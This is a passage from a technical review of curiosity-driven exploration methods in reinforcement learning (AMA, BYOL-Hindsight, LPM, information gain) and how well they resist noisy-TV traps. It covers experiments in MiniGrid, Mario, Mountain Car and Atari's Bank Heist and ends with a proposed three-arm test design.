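In MiniGrid, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used η = 1 and λ = 0.1, which gives −9v. They also clipped the reward to between 0 and 1, so negative values became zero. In the video games, they used η = 2 and λ = 1, which gives −v, and didn't clip the reward. A well-trained agent should therefore avoid the noise in those games rather than be indifferent to it.

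They also tested other settings. The MiniGrid figures below are the number of new states an agent visited, and the Mario figures are the greatest distance it reached.

| Game | η | λ | 1 − η/λ | Without the noise action | With the noise action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 0.5 | 0.1 | −4 | 100 | 70 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 115 | 107 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
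| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 |
| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |

The Mario results fit the formula well. The noise action reduced the distance only in the two rows where the formula leaves a positive reward for noise, and it reduced it more where that reward was larger.

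By the formula, the noise should cancel at η = λ = 1, but in MiniGrid the agent visited only 5 states with the noise action available, possibly because the network never reached the ideal variance. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the network tended not to predict uncertainty because MiniGrid's observations are sparse. If it predicts only a fraction q of the ideal value, the leftover reward is v(1 − qη/λ), which is zero or less only if q is at least λ/η. The network therefore has to predict the full variance at η = λ = 1, but only a tenth of it at η = 1 and λ = 0.1.

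By the same calculation, for the other rows at λ = 0.1, the network needs to predict 20% of the ideal variance at η = 0.5, 10% at η = 1 and 5% at η = 2. With the noise action, the agent kept 70%, 92% and 93% of its coverage in those three rows.

Clipping may also have contributed, if Mavor-Parker and colleagues used it in these runs. Noisy frames produce errors above and below the average. At η = λ these differences cancel over time, but not if clipping removes the negative ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the agent then earns about 0.4s per noisy frame on average. At λ = 0.1, a frame would need an error ten times the average to earn anything.

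This does not explain the results without noise, where v is zero. As λ grows, the predicted variance shrinks and AMA turns into ordinary prediction-error curiosity, which explored MiniGrid well when there was no noise. But AMA visited only 44 states in MiniGrid at λ = 10, while the same increase in λ produced the best result in the table for Mario. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do not report the spread of these figures. The MiniGrid counts also come from an early version of their code that recorded only one of 16 parallel copies of the game.

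### Learnable errors that look like noise

The derivation assumed that the mean head had finished learning. If its forecast is still wrong and its total expected squared error is e, including the part that more learning could remove, the same steps give an ideal variance of e/λ and a leftover reward of e(1 − η/λ). At η = λ, the reward is zero even though the agent still has something to learn.

AMA therefore rewards errors that are larger than the variance head predicts, whatever their cause. In a new room, both heads are untrained, so the error is usually larger than predicted and the agent gets a reward. If the variance head learns to predict these errors before the mean head has learned the room, the reward disappears too early. A high predicted variance also slows the mean head's learning, because the loss divides its error by that variance.

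This can be an advantage. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, an earlier version of the work, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) split prediction error into noise, bias (error that remains because the model can't represent the truth) and variance (error from too little data). They argue that an agent should seek only the error from too little data. AMA's variance head can learn to predict bias as well as noise, so AMA might have stopped seeking out the laser marks that held the agent in Savinov and Lillicrap's maze.

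Unfamiliar states are a more serious problem. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that noise estimates may be unreliable on data unlike the training data, so the reward may become less reliable as the agent moves into new territory. If the variance head predicts a lot of noise in a room it has never seen, it cancels the reward for entering just when the agent needs it. They found that some randomness in the policy, along with clipping in MiniGrid, offset these misleading rewards. They suggest that the learning algorithm used in the video games, which limits how far each update can change the policy, may also have helped.

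Despite this weakness, AMA performed well against photographs and static in the environments Mavor-Parker and colleagues built. But those environments don't test the weakness very hard, because the noise action is available everywhere and the variance head gets many training examples of its effects.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues introduce their method with a bet on a hidden die. You bet on 6 and learn that you have lost. You couldn't have predicted the loss, but you can now infer that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which made the loss certain. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't infer this, and might learn something from another bet. They therefore reward the agent for outcomes it still can't explain in hindsight, rather than for those it failed to predict.

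BYOL-Hindsight does this by adding networks to BYOL-Explore. A *generator* takes the agent's summary of the past, its action and the outcome, and produces a *hindsight vector* z of 256 numbers. A *reconstructor* then receives the past, the action and z, and tries to reproduce the encoding of the outcome. Writing s for the past and f for the reconstructor, its error is

reconstruction error = ‖s′ − f(s, a, z)‖²

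Suppose the agent presses a remote control and the television switches to a random channel, in this case channel 5. BYOL-Explore can't predict the channel, so its error stays high. In BYOL-Hindsight, z can record that the channel was 5. Once the reconstructor has learned what channel 5 looks like, its error is close to zero, however unpredictable the next press is.

### Preventing a copy

The generator could also defeat the purpose of the method by copying the whole outcome into z. The reconstruction error would then be zero everywhere, including in rooms the agent had never seen, and its curiosity would vanish. To prevent this, Jarrett and colleagues require z to carry no information about the past or the action. They measure violations with

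log [ p(z | s, a) / p(z) ]

This is zero if z is just as likely whatever the agent has seen and done. Its average is the *mutual information* between z and the state-action pair.

The die example shows why this rules out a copy. If z only records whether the bet won or lost, it is "lost" with probability 5/6 after a bet on 6 and 1/2 after a bet on an even number, so z contains information about the bet. If z is instead a possible roll of the die, its distribution is the same for both bets. After a lost bet on 6, the generator picks a number from 1 to 5 at random, so each has probability 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/6. After a win, z must be 6, which also has probability 1/6. Each number has probability 1/6 after a bet on an even number too.

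If the agent doesn't press the remote, the television draws no channel, but leaving z blank in that case would reveal the action. The generator must therefore make up a channel number when the agent hasn't pressed, and the reconstructor must learn to ignore it. The reparameterization lemma guarantees that such a z exists, since it lets us treat the draw as happening at every step. The generator receives 256 random numbers as an extra input so that it can choose the made-up channel at random.

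In practice, the agent can't calculate the probabilities in the formula, so Jarrett and colleagues train a third network, the *critic*, to pick out a transition's z from among those of other transitions in the same batch. The generator learns to produce z that the critic can't match to their transitions. With one matching z and 31 others, the critic's estimate can't exceed log₂ 32 = 5 bits, so it can't distinguish a moderate leak from a complete copy. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value only as the number of comparisons grows without limit.

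### What the guarantee assumes

The full reward in the theory is

intrinsic reward = reconstruction error / κ + violation of independence

where κ is a positive weight. Jarrett and colleagues prove two things about it. If κ is small enough, the reward is at least as large as the KL divergence between the true environment and the agent's model, which is the learnable part of the log loss. And with the best possible networks, the reward is zero for every state and action that the policy visits. An agent with such networks would have no reason to keep pressing a noise button.

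The second result assumes *realizability*, meaning that the networks can represent both the environment's true dynamics and the right distribution of z. It describes the ideal solution, which training may not reach. It also uses the true measure of independence, not the critic's estimate.

The condition on κ is

½·log(πκ) ≤ H(s′ | s, a, z) + KL( p(z | s, a) ‖ p(z) )

where π is the number 3.14. For outcomes that we could list one by one, such as die rolls, the right-hand side falls to zero at the ideal solution, so κ can't be more than 1/π, or about 0.32. Jarrett and colleagues trained their networks with a value of 1. They also report that the independence term made little or no difference to the agent's reward, so they dropped it there and used it only to train the networks. The agent in the experiments therefore received the reconstruction error alone, which the theorem doesn't cover.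 The theory explains why the design should work, but the evidence that it does has to come from the experiments.

### How much z gives away

BYOL-Hindsight explored all of Jarrett and colleagues' maze even when it could switch the noise on, although it took slightly longer to adapt when the pixels appeared at random times. Jarrett and colleagues also examined z in Montezuma's Revenge, where its reconstruction error became very small but never reached zero, so z had missed some of the noise. The noise it missed could still trap an agent that has learned everything else within reach.

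The opposite fault is leakage, where z contains information the agent could have predicted. To measure it, they added a third model, which received only z, to the two they had used to check the effect of stickiness. With sticky actions, the third model had the largest error. They conclude that some information leaks into z but that training removes much of it. They add that even a tiny leak could matter, because the room number determines much of what is on the screen. In a game with 16 rooms, 4 bits would identify the room.

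In another test, Jarrett and colleagues added noise to the bottom of each frame, in a strip of grey patches drawn from a different distribution for each action. A model given the past and the action predicted the game picture well but not the strip. With z added, it reproduced both. A model given only z reproduced neither, and the main character never appeared in its output. A model given z and the action reproduced the strip very well but still not the game.

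This is what a successful separation should look like. z held the random draw, and the action was needed to turn it into patches. Jarrett and colleagues show one representative example, with large patches that are easy to inspect by eye, so we can't tell from this example how well the separation holds for finer noise.

The strength of BYOL-Hindsight's independence requirement also affects exploration. A setting called the *temperature* controls how severely training penalises leaks. In the game without sticky actions, which has hardly any noise, agents that received only the curiosity reward explored better at low temperatures, where the penalty is stricter. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that at higher temperatures more predictable information leaks into z, which reduces the reward for new places.

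### Paying for improvement

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for changes in its model's reliability, which avoids the need to separate noise from novelty. The agent is rewarded for learning how the lamp switch works, because the model's error falls, but not for tossing the fair coin, because the error doesn't change.

Improvement is hard to measure because the agent sees individual errors, not averages. Suppose its model gives heads a probability of 0.6 and has stopped changing. The squared error is 0.16 after heads and 0.36 after tails, so tails followed by heads looks like an improvement of 0.2 even though the model has learned nothing. Bhaskara and Wang tested a version of Schmidhuber's reward in their half-noisy grid and found that the agent received spurious rewards on the noisy squares because the comparison relied on a single sample. They note that such an agent can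 do worse than one moving at random.

Hou and colleagues designed LPM to compare the current error with an expected error instead. It uses two networks. The *dynamics model* takes the current observation and action and forecasts the next observation. After each step, the agent records the logarithm of its average squared error:

ε = log( ‖o′ − ô‖² / D )

Here o′ is the actual next observation, ô is the forecast, and D is the number of components in the observation. The agent stores ε, along with the observation and action that led to it, in a fixed-length queue.

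The second network is the *error model*, g. It learns from the queue to predict ε for a given observation and action. The agent updates both networks at regular intervals. Since the queue holds errors from before the latest update, g estimates how badly the previous version of the dynamics model would have done. The reward is the difference:

intrinsic reward = g(o, a) − ε

The agent receives no curiosity reward until the queue is full.

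Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the ratio of the old error to the new one. If the error halves, whether from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02, the agent earns log 2, or 0.69. For a screen of static, the expected error is the same before and after each update, so the reward averages zero. The reward still fluctuates because some random frames are easier to predict than others.

AMA rewards errors larger than predicted, while LPM rewards errors smaller than predicted. As a result, LPM may penalize the agent when it first enters a new place. Suppose LPM's error predictor g has been trained only on familiar corridors and predicts an error of 0.01, but the error in a new room is 0.5. The reward is log(0.01/0.5) = −3.9. After an update, g may predict 0.5 there while the dynamics model's error has fallen to 0.25, which gives a reward of log(0.5/0.25) = +0.69. The agent has to come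 back, or stay long enough, to get this positive reward.

The penalty isn't necessarily decisive. Hou and colleagues report that in Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, the curiosity reward rose sharply after the agent entered a region it hadn't seen.

This reward also works poorly when the agent can't avoid the noise. Suppose learning reduces the learnable part of an error from 1 to 0.5. Without noise, the reward is log(1/0.5), or about 0.69. If every observation also carries noise with a squared error of 100, the reward is log(101/100.5), or about 0.005. The noise doesn't attract the agent, but it removes nearly all of the reward for learning.

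### How strong the formal claims are

Hou and colleagues relate their reward to *information gain*, which measures how much new data changes a learner's beliefs. In their main theorem, the reward is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant c. The reward is zero when the information gain is zero and, under a further condition, only when the information gain is zero.

They describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem proves only a lower bound, which doesn't ensure that a larger reward means more information. If c = 1, one transition could have an information gain of 1 and a reward of 5, while another had an information gain of 2 and a reward of 3. Both satisfy the theorem, but the agent would prefer the less informative one.

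The theorem's reward also differs slightly from the algorithm's. It averages the old error over all the models the learner considers possible, whereas LPM has one dynamics model and averages over its recent errors. The theorem also assumes that the probability of the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is hard without their assumption of Gaussian noise.

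A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary. It compares LPM's reward with a simpler one that uses the error of a single earlier model. According to the theorem, the simpler reward can be negative even when the learner has gained information. This can happen only if the earlier model fits the data better than the new one. But Hou and colleagues recommend choosing the model that fits the data best as the new model, so no earlier model can fit better. The theorem holds for other choices, so it doesn't show that the error model is needed when their recommendation is followed.

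### Tests with noise on demand

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. In Hou and colleagues' test with the pairs of handwritten digits, LPM's rewards for random and predictable transitions both reached zero after about 150 training steps. AMA's rewards took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then they differed between the two kinds of transition. An agent using AMA could therefore have favoured noise for a while, even if it later stopped.

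They then tested exploration in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 states, using only curiosity rewards. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, choosing to stay idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. LPM visited the most states in both versions, 1,434 with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the idle action, averaged over ten runs.

Without noise, the best method was EDT, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2025 and which visited 1,276 states. It keeps a memory of the current episode and rewards the agent for reaching states that are far from everything in it, where distance reflects travel time. Hou and colleagues give LPM's average over all three versions as 1,347.6, which implies about 1,269 without noise. LPM visited more states with noise than without it, probably because of chance or details of the maze, since nothing in its reward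 makes the agent explore better when there is noise.

Another experiment used Mountain Car, a simple control task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Hou and colleagues added a control. Whenever the agent set it above zero, the car froze and the agent saw random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The table shows the share of 100 regions of the state space that each method visited, averaged over five runs.

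| Method | Without noise | With the noise control | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 35% |
| EME | 89.2% | 32.5% | 64% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 39% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Inverse dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

EME (Wang et al., 2024) rewards the agent for the distance between successive states, multiplied by a capped factor.

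LPM lost the least coverage, but it also started from a lower level than four of the other methods. With noise, it leads ensemble disagreement by only 6 percentage points, and Hou and colleagues give LPM's result as 67.0 ± 14.6. We can't conclude from five runs that it explores more than an ensemble under this kind of noise. The drop for inverse dynamics features, from 91% to 13%, is much too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

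Even an agent indifferent to noise should lose some coverage here, because the car can't move while the noise control is on. An agent that set the control at random, equally often above and below zero, would be unable to move the car half the time. LPM's reward gives the agent no reason to seek the noise, but it doesn't directly penalize triggering it.

AMA's result conflicts with the robustness that Mavor-Parker and colleagues found. Even without noise, AMA did badly, visiting far fewer regions than curiosity based on inverse dynamics features. With no noise to subtract, it shouldn't be at such a disadvantage unless its variance head was also cancelling learnable errors. Unsuitable settings are a plausible cause, since AMA's behaviour in MiniGrid depended heavily on λ. The result is stronger evidence that AMA is hard to transfer to a new task than that it can't resist this kind of noise.

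Hou and colleagues also gave agents in six Atari games idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. The agents received game points as well as curiosity rewards. LPM did best in four of the six games. When the noise was available, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME had the highest score in Space Invaders without noise but lost all of it with noise. These game scores are only indirect evidence about exploration.

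LPM needs two networks, and Hou and colleagues estimate that it takes about as much computation as AMA and considerably less than an ensemble.

### Information gain

Learning progress is a practical substitute for a reward that ignores noise by definition. Let θ stand for the possible models of the environment and D for new data. The information gain is

IG = KL( p(θ | D) ‖ p(θ) )

which compares the learner's beliefs after seeing the data with its beliefs before. If the data leave its beliefs unchanged, the reward is zero, however surprising the data were. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter take up the problem of seeking knowledge in random environments in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013).

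Suppose an agent thinks that a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If the first toss is tails, the coin must be fair, and the agent gains 1 bit. If it is heads, the probability that the coin is fair drops from 1/2 to 1/3, and the agent gains only 0.08 bits. The agent expects heads with probability 0.75, so the expected gain from the first toss is

0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.31 bits

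Once the agent has seen tails, every later toss still has a surprisal of 1 bit but an information gain of zero. Similarly, a remote control would stop being rewarding once the agent knew the odds of each channel.

The contrast with other rewards also holds over long horizons. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can inspect its world or keep a random display running. Under a reward based on visit counts, every optimal policy for horizons of at least 64 skips the inspection, because the display supplies more observations with low counts. Rewards for surprise also favour the display, even though the agent already knows how random it is.

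According to *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward bonus that never fades may also pull the final policy away from the best one for the task.

Information gain is hard to use directly because calculating it takes so much computation. The agent has to maintain a probability distribution over possible models and update it with each observation. For the coin, the agent tracks only one number, but a neural network that predicts images may have millions of parameters. Researchers approximate the distribution with Gaussian processes or Bayesian neural networks, which Hou and colleagues describe as computationally demanding and hard to scale to visual tasks such as Atari.

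## Traps that games already contain, and how to test for them

Researchers built most of the traps described so far by adding noise. The Atari game Bank Heist already has one. The player drives a getaway car through four mazes, robbing banks and avoiding police cars or dropping dynamite to destroy them. Each time the car enters or leaves a maze through the side of the screen, the banks move to new places.

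Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed the trap in gameplay videos from the 2017 paper that introduced curiosity based on inverse dynamics features. With curiosity as its only reward, the agent kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite. It couldn't predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode, so both kept producing prediction errors.

The dynamite works like a button, because the agent can drop it while driving around. The banks are more like a television in a particular place, because the agent has to reach the edge of the maze to move them.

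Almost all Atari games are deterministic, but they can still contain events that an agent can't predict from the screen. If Bank Heist is deterministic, the same sequence of joystick actions always puts the banks in the same places, though those places probably depend on something in the game's memory that the screen doesn't show. Burda and colleagues point out that seeing only part of the environment can cause the same problem for an agent as true randomness.

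### A trap with a high score or a low one

Two groups have studied the trap in Bank Heist, and they disagree about what it does to an agent's score.

In their 2021 version, Mavor-Parker and colleagues recorded the game score and the average number of maze pixels the car crossed per episode. When the agent began moving the banks by driving in and out, its coverage of the maze fell sharply. Its score rose because a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which earned points without any driving. When they added AMA's noise forecast to the same agent, it covered more of the maze but scored poorly.

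The 2022 version reports only coverage. The inverse dynamics agent again explored at first and then fell into the trap, while the version with AMA avoided it. Most of the other methods seemed relatively unaffected by the trap, but they didn't explore especially well.

Jarrett and colleagues used only the score. BYOL-Explore's score stalled almost immediately, which they attribute to the trap, while BYOL-Hindsight scored far higher. The result was the same with and without a stickiness of 0.1, and whether or not the agents also received game points as a reward.

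| | Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2021 version | Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2022 version | Jarrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that failed | Inverse dynamics features | Inverse dynamics features | BYOL-Explore |
| Measure | Maze coverage and score | Maze coverage | Score |
| Sign of the trap | Coverage falls while score rises | Coverage falls | Score stays low |
| Runs per method | 3 | 5 | 3 |

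Judging the 2021 agents by score would have made the trapped agent look like the better explorer. BYOL-Explore's low score is therefore puzzling, because if it was driving in and out of mazes like the inverse dynamics agent, banks should sometimes have reappeared under its car too. It may have been caught or run out of fuel before this earned it many points, or it may have been doing something else. Jarrett and colleagues write that an agent rewarded for prediction error would endlessly enter and exit mazes, but they don't report how often BYOL-Explore did so.

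The two groups also describe the exits differently. Mavor-Parker and colleagues stress that the banks move, while Jarrett and colleagues say that entering a new city loads an entirely different maze. If both are right, driving out of a maze is a good way to explore until the agent has seen all the layouts, and becomes a trap only after that. An agent that passed quickly through all four mazes would cross few pixels in each, so its pixel coverage would be low even though it had found them all.

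The evidence for a trap is therefore strongest for the inverse dynamics agent, because a video shows the loop and coverage fell when the loop began. The evidence for BYOL-Explore is indirect. BYOL-Hindsight, which has the same underlying design but a reward that leaves out most of the noise, did much better. This suggests that unpredictable events spoiled BYOL-Explore's reward, but not that they caused it to enter the loop.

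We can't tell from the runs with sticky actions whether stickiness made the trap worse, because BYOL-Explore had already failed without them and its score had little room to fall further. The runs do show that BYOL-Hindsight could cope with the game's own unpredictability and sticky actions together. A researcher who ran only the sticky version might have blamed stickiness for a failure that also happens without it.

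### What scores and coverage leave out

The score can be a reasonable measure of exploration. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers often guide players through a game by rewarding them for reaching new things, so an agent that seeks novelty tends to collect points. Jarrett and colleagues make a similar argument about Bank Heist, where an agent that wants to keep reaching new cities has to survive by destroying police cars and robbing banks to refuel on the way out.

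Their own results show the limits of this argument. After 1.2 million training steps without sticky actions, an agent rewarded for both curiosity and game points had earned almost 20,000 points, while one rewarded only for curiosity had earned about 2,000. These figures appear to be for BYOL-Hindsight. The curiosity-only agent later overtook the other. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the agent rewarded for points stayed longer in each city to rob more banks and destroy more police cars. If so, its tenfold lead in points was not a tenfold lead in exploration, and may have come partly from exploring less.

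Coverage is closer to what we want to measure, but it can also mislead. In Bank Heist, the average coverage per episode depends on how long the agent survives. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an AMA agent predicting raw pixels could avoid the police by never robbing a bank. Its episodes became so long that they exceeded the 10 million steps of training. Two of its five runs explored well, two explored extremely well, and one stopped exploring, so an average would not describe any of them. Some of the extra coverage may have come from having more time to drive around, so counting coverage over a fixed number of steps would be fairer.

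Coverage is also misleading if it counts states that exist only because of noise. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* describes a grid with a noisy television, whose changing display raised the number of possible states to 371. The RND agent visited 91% of these states and the goal-seeking agent 36%, but the paper attributes the RND agent's lead to the uninformative states that the television added.

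Mavor-Parker and colleagues found in MiniGrid that agents that visited more states also earned more task reward. However, they had to change how they scaled the rewards before the agents reliably returned to the goal. The result supports using coverage as a measure in MiniGrid, but turning exploration into task reward also depends on other parts of the training method.

### Beyond video games

Mavor-Parker and colleagues expect noise that an agent can seek out to matter more in the real world than sticky actions do. They give the hypothetical example of a warehouse robot distracted by another robot. They also warn that a curious recommender system, which chooses what to show people, might be rewarded for behaviour its designers never intended. They test neither case and describe their work as "very far from any real world deployment".

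There is experimental evidence from people, though, in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Participants did a task with an optional random area. Each state appeared as a picture on a screen, and choosing one of three disks led to another picture. Participants had to find a picture worth money, five times in all.

The route to the money ran through six ordinary states. A wrong choice led to one of two dead ends, from which participants could return to the start. At the fourth state, one disk led instead to a picture drawn at random from a set of 50, none of which paid anything. From there, one disk always led back to the fourth state and the other two led to another random picture.

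Participants knew there were three paying pictures, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Modirshanechi and colleagues arranged the task so that each participant would almost certainly find the same one every time, and varied its value between participants. Those who found 4 francs had no financial reason to search further, while those who found 2 francs could hope to find a picture worth more.

During the first search, the 57 participants in the analysis learned to avoid the dead ends, but they spent more time in the random area in the second half of the search than in the first. In the later searches, participants who had found a smaller prize searched longer and spent a larger share of their time in the random area. The 2-franc group's searches didn't become noticeably shorter from one round to the next. Even some participants in the 4-franc group kept visiting the random area.

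When Modirshanechi and colleagues later asked participants to draw how the pictures were connected, 30 of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the dead ends to the last state before the prize, so participants weren't simply lost. The abstract of *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* reports that novelty explained participants' choices better than surprise or information gain did.

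This does not fit easily with the idea behind LPM. Hou and colleagues based LPM partly on a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that people monitor their own learning progress. People who monitored it perfectly should lose interest in the random area once they understood it.

But the experiment doesn't show that people fall into the same kind of trap as BYOL-Explore. A participant would need more than 200 random moves on average to see all 50 pictures, so the area could keep showing new ones for a long time. The 2-franc group also had a reason to look there, since they didn't know where the better prizes were. The 4-franc group is cleaner evidence, but only some of its members kept exploring. The experiment also had no group that was shown random pictures regardless of what its members chose, so we can't separate the effect of the randomness from the effect of being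 able to choose it.

### A test with three arms

A researcher could separate these effects in an artificial agent by training it in three versions of the same environment, each with a button that has no effect on the task.

- In the **noise-free arm**, the button does nothing.
- In the **fixed-rate arm**, noise appears in a set share of frames, whatever the agent does.
- In the **on-demand arm**, the same noise appears only when the agent presses the button.

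Jarrett and colleagues' maze comes close to this design because it had a version for each arm, but a few changes would make the comparison cleaner.

The first is to match the amount of noise at the start of training. An agent that chooses at random among seven actions presses the button on one step in seven, so a fixed rate of about 14% would give untrained agents the same amount of noise in both noisy arms. If agents with the button later receive more noise, it is because they press it more often. The playback control suggested earlier could then show how much of any harm comes from the extra noise itself.

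The noise should cover only part of the agent's view, so that pressing the button doesn't also hide the environment. Episodes should have a fixed length, so that an agent can't collect more reward by staying alive. The agents should receive no task reward, because it could draw them away from the button and hide the button's effect.

The researcher would record three things:

- **Coverage:** the number of different places the agent visits in a fixed number of steps, ignoring any images that the noise adds.
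- **Button use:** the share of steps on which the agent presses the button, compared with the noise-free arm.
- **Intrinsic reward over time:** the average for noisy steps and for other steps, recorded separately.

The last of these shows what attracts the agent. For example, Le and colleagues compared the intrinsic reward at seven points in an episode of their maze, and both plain RND and RND with a memory gave the highest reward for watching television. Repeating the comparison throughout training would also show whether the attraction fades.

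| Coverage compared with the noise-free arm | Button use in the on-demand arm | Reward for noisy steps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much lower in the on-demand arm only | Rises and stays high | Stays high | The agent is in an action-dependent trap |
| Lower in the on-demand arm, then recovers | Rises, then falls | Fades | The noise distracts the agent until it has learned enough about it |
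| Lower in both noisy arms by a similar amount | No higher than without noise | Stays high | The noise hides the useful part of the reward, but the agent doesn't seek it out |
| Lower in the on-demand arm only | No higher than without noise | Any | Something other than choosing noise is interfering with exploration |
| About the same in all arms | No higher than without noise | Close to that for other familiar steps | The method resists this noise |

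The last row requires checking that the agent explores well in the noise-free arm. If it doesn't, noise can't make its exploration much worse, so similar results in all three arms are weak evidence of resistance. Many of the methods had this problem in Bank Heist.

An agent that has explored everything may also start pressing the button because nothing else gives it a reward. This would not reduce coverage, so the researcher should check when button use begins to rise. If it rises while large parts of the environment are still unexplored, the noise is distracting the agent from exploring.

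### Changing the number of images

The researcher should repeat the test with different numbers of noise images, because prediction error and novelty depend on this number differently. Suppose each press shows one of N fixed pictures of random pixels, all equally likely. The best forecast under squared error is the average of the pictures, and its error is 1 − 1/N times the error for endless static. The last column of the table uses the earlier formula for the chance of a new picture.

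| Number of images | Irreducible error, relative to endless static | Chance that the next image is new after 10,000 presses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 97% | 0% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 82% |
| A new one at every press | 100% | 100% |

When the button always shows the same image, the agent has nothing left to predict once it learns what the button does. If it still presses the button constantly, irreducible prediction error can't be the reason. This condition would catch design faults, such as a button that also protects the agent from danger.

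Replacing the 30 images with endless static hardly changes the irreducible error, so an agent rewarded for prediction error should press the button about equally often in both cases. An agent rewarded for novelty should soon press the button less often when it shows only the 30 images.

### How many runs

Three runs per arm, as in many of the experiments described here, can reveal only very large effects. Suppose the button makes no difference and every run produces a different coverage figure. There are 20 equally likely ways to divide the six results between the on-demand and fixed-rate arms, so there is a 1 in 20 chance that all three on-demand runs will score below all three fixed-rate runs by luck. With five runs per arm, the chance is 1 in 252.

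The researcher should also plot every run separately. If two of five agents fall into the trap and three escape, the average will look as if all five lost a moderate amount of coverage.

### Adapting the test to Bank Heist

The same design could determine what happened in Bank Heist, but the game would have to be modified. In the noise-free arm, the banks would always return to the same places and the dynamite would explode after a fixed delay. In the fixed-rate arm, the banks would move and the dynamite would explode at random times, regardless of the agent's actions. The original game would serve as the on-demand arm. Such changes are practical, since the STORI benchmark already includes Atari games modified to have different kinds of randomness.

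Besides the score, the researcher would record how often the car left a maze, how often it dropped dynamite, how many different mazes it reached and how much of each it covered. If BYOL-Explore left mazes far more often in the original game than in the noise-free arm, without reaching any new ones, that would be good evidence that it was caught in the loop.

### What a sticky-action run leaves untested

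Researchers sometimes use sticky actions to test whether a curiosity method can handle randomness, as Dean and colleagues did. A good result shows that the method tolerates a small amount of noise in its controls. It doesn't show what the agent would do with a much richer source of noise, or with noise it could produce anywhere by repeating one action, or whether it would lose interest in a stream of images that never repeat. Sticky actions can't create any of these conditions, because they only determine when the game carries out an action the agent has requested.

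A bad result in Bank Heist is also hard to interpret. The cause may be the noise or the extra difficulty, as in Montezuma's Revenge, or it may be something that was already in the game. Running the game without sticky actions would rule out this last possibility if the agent then explored well.
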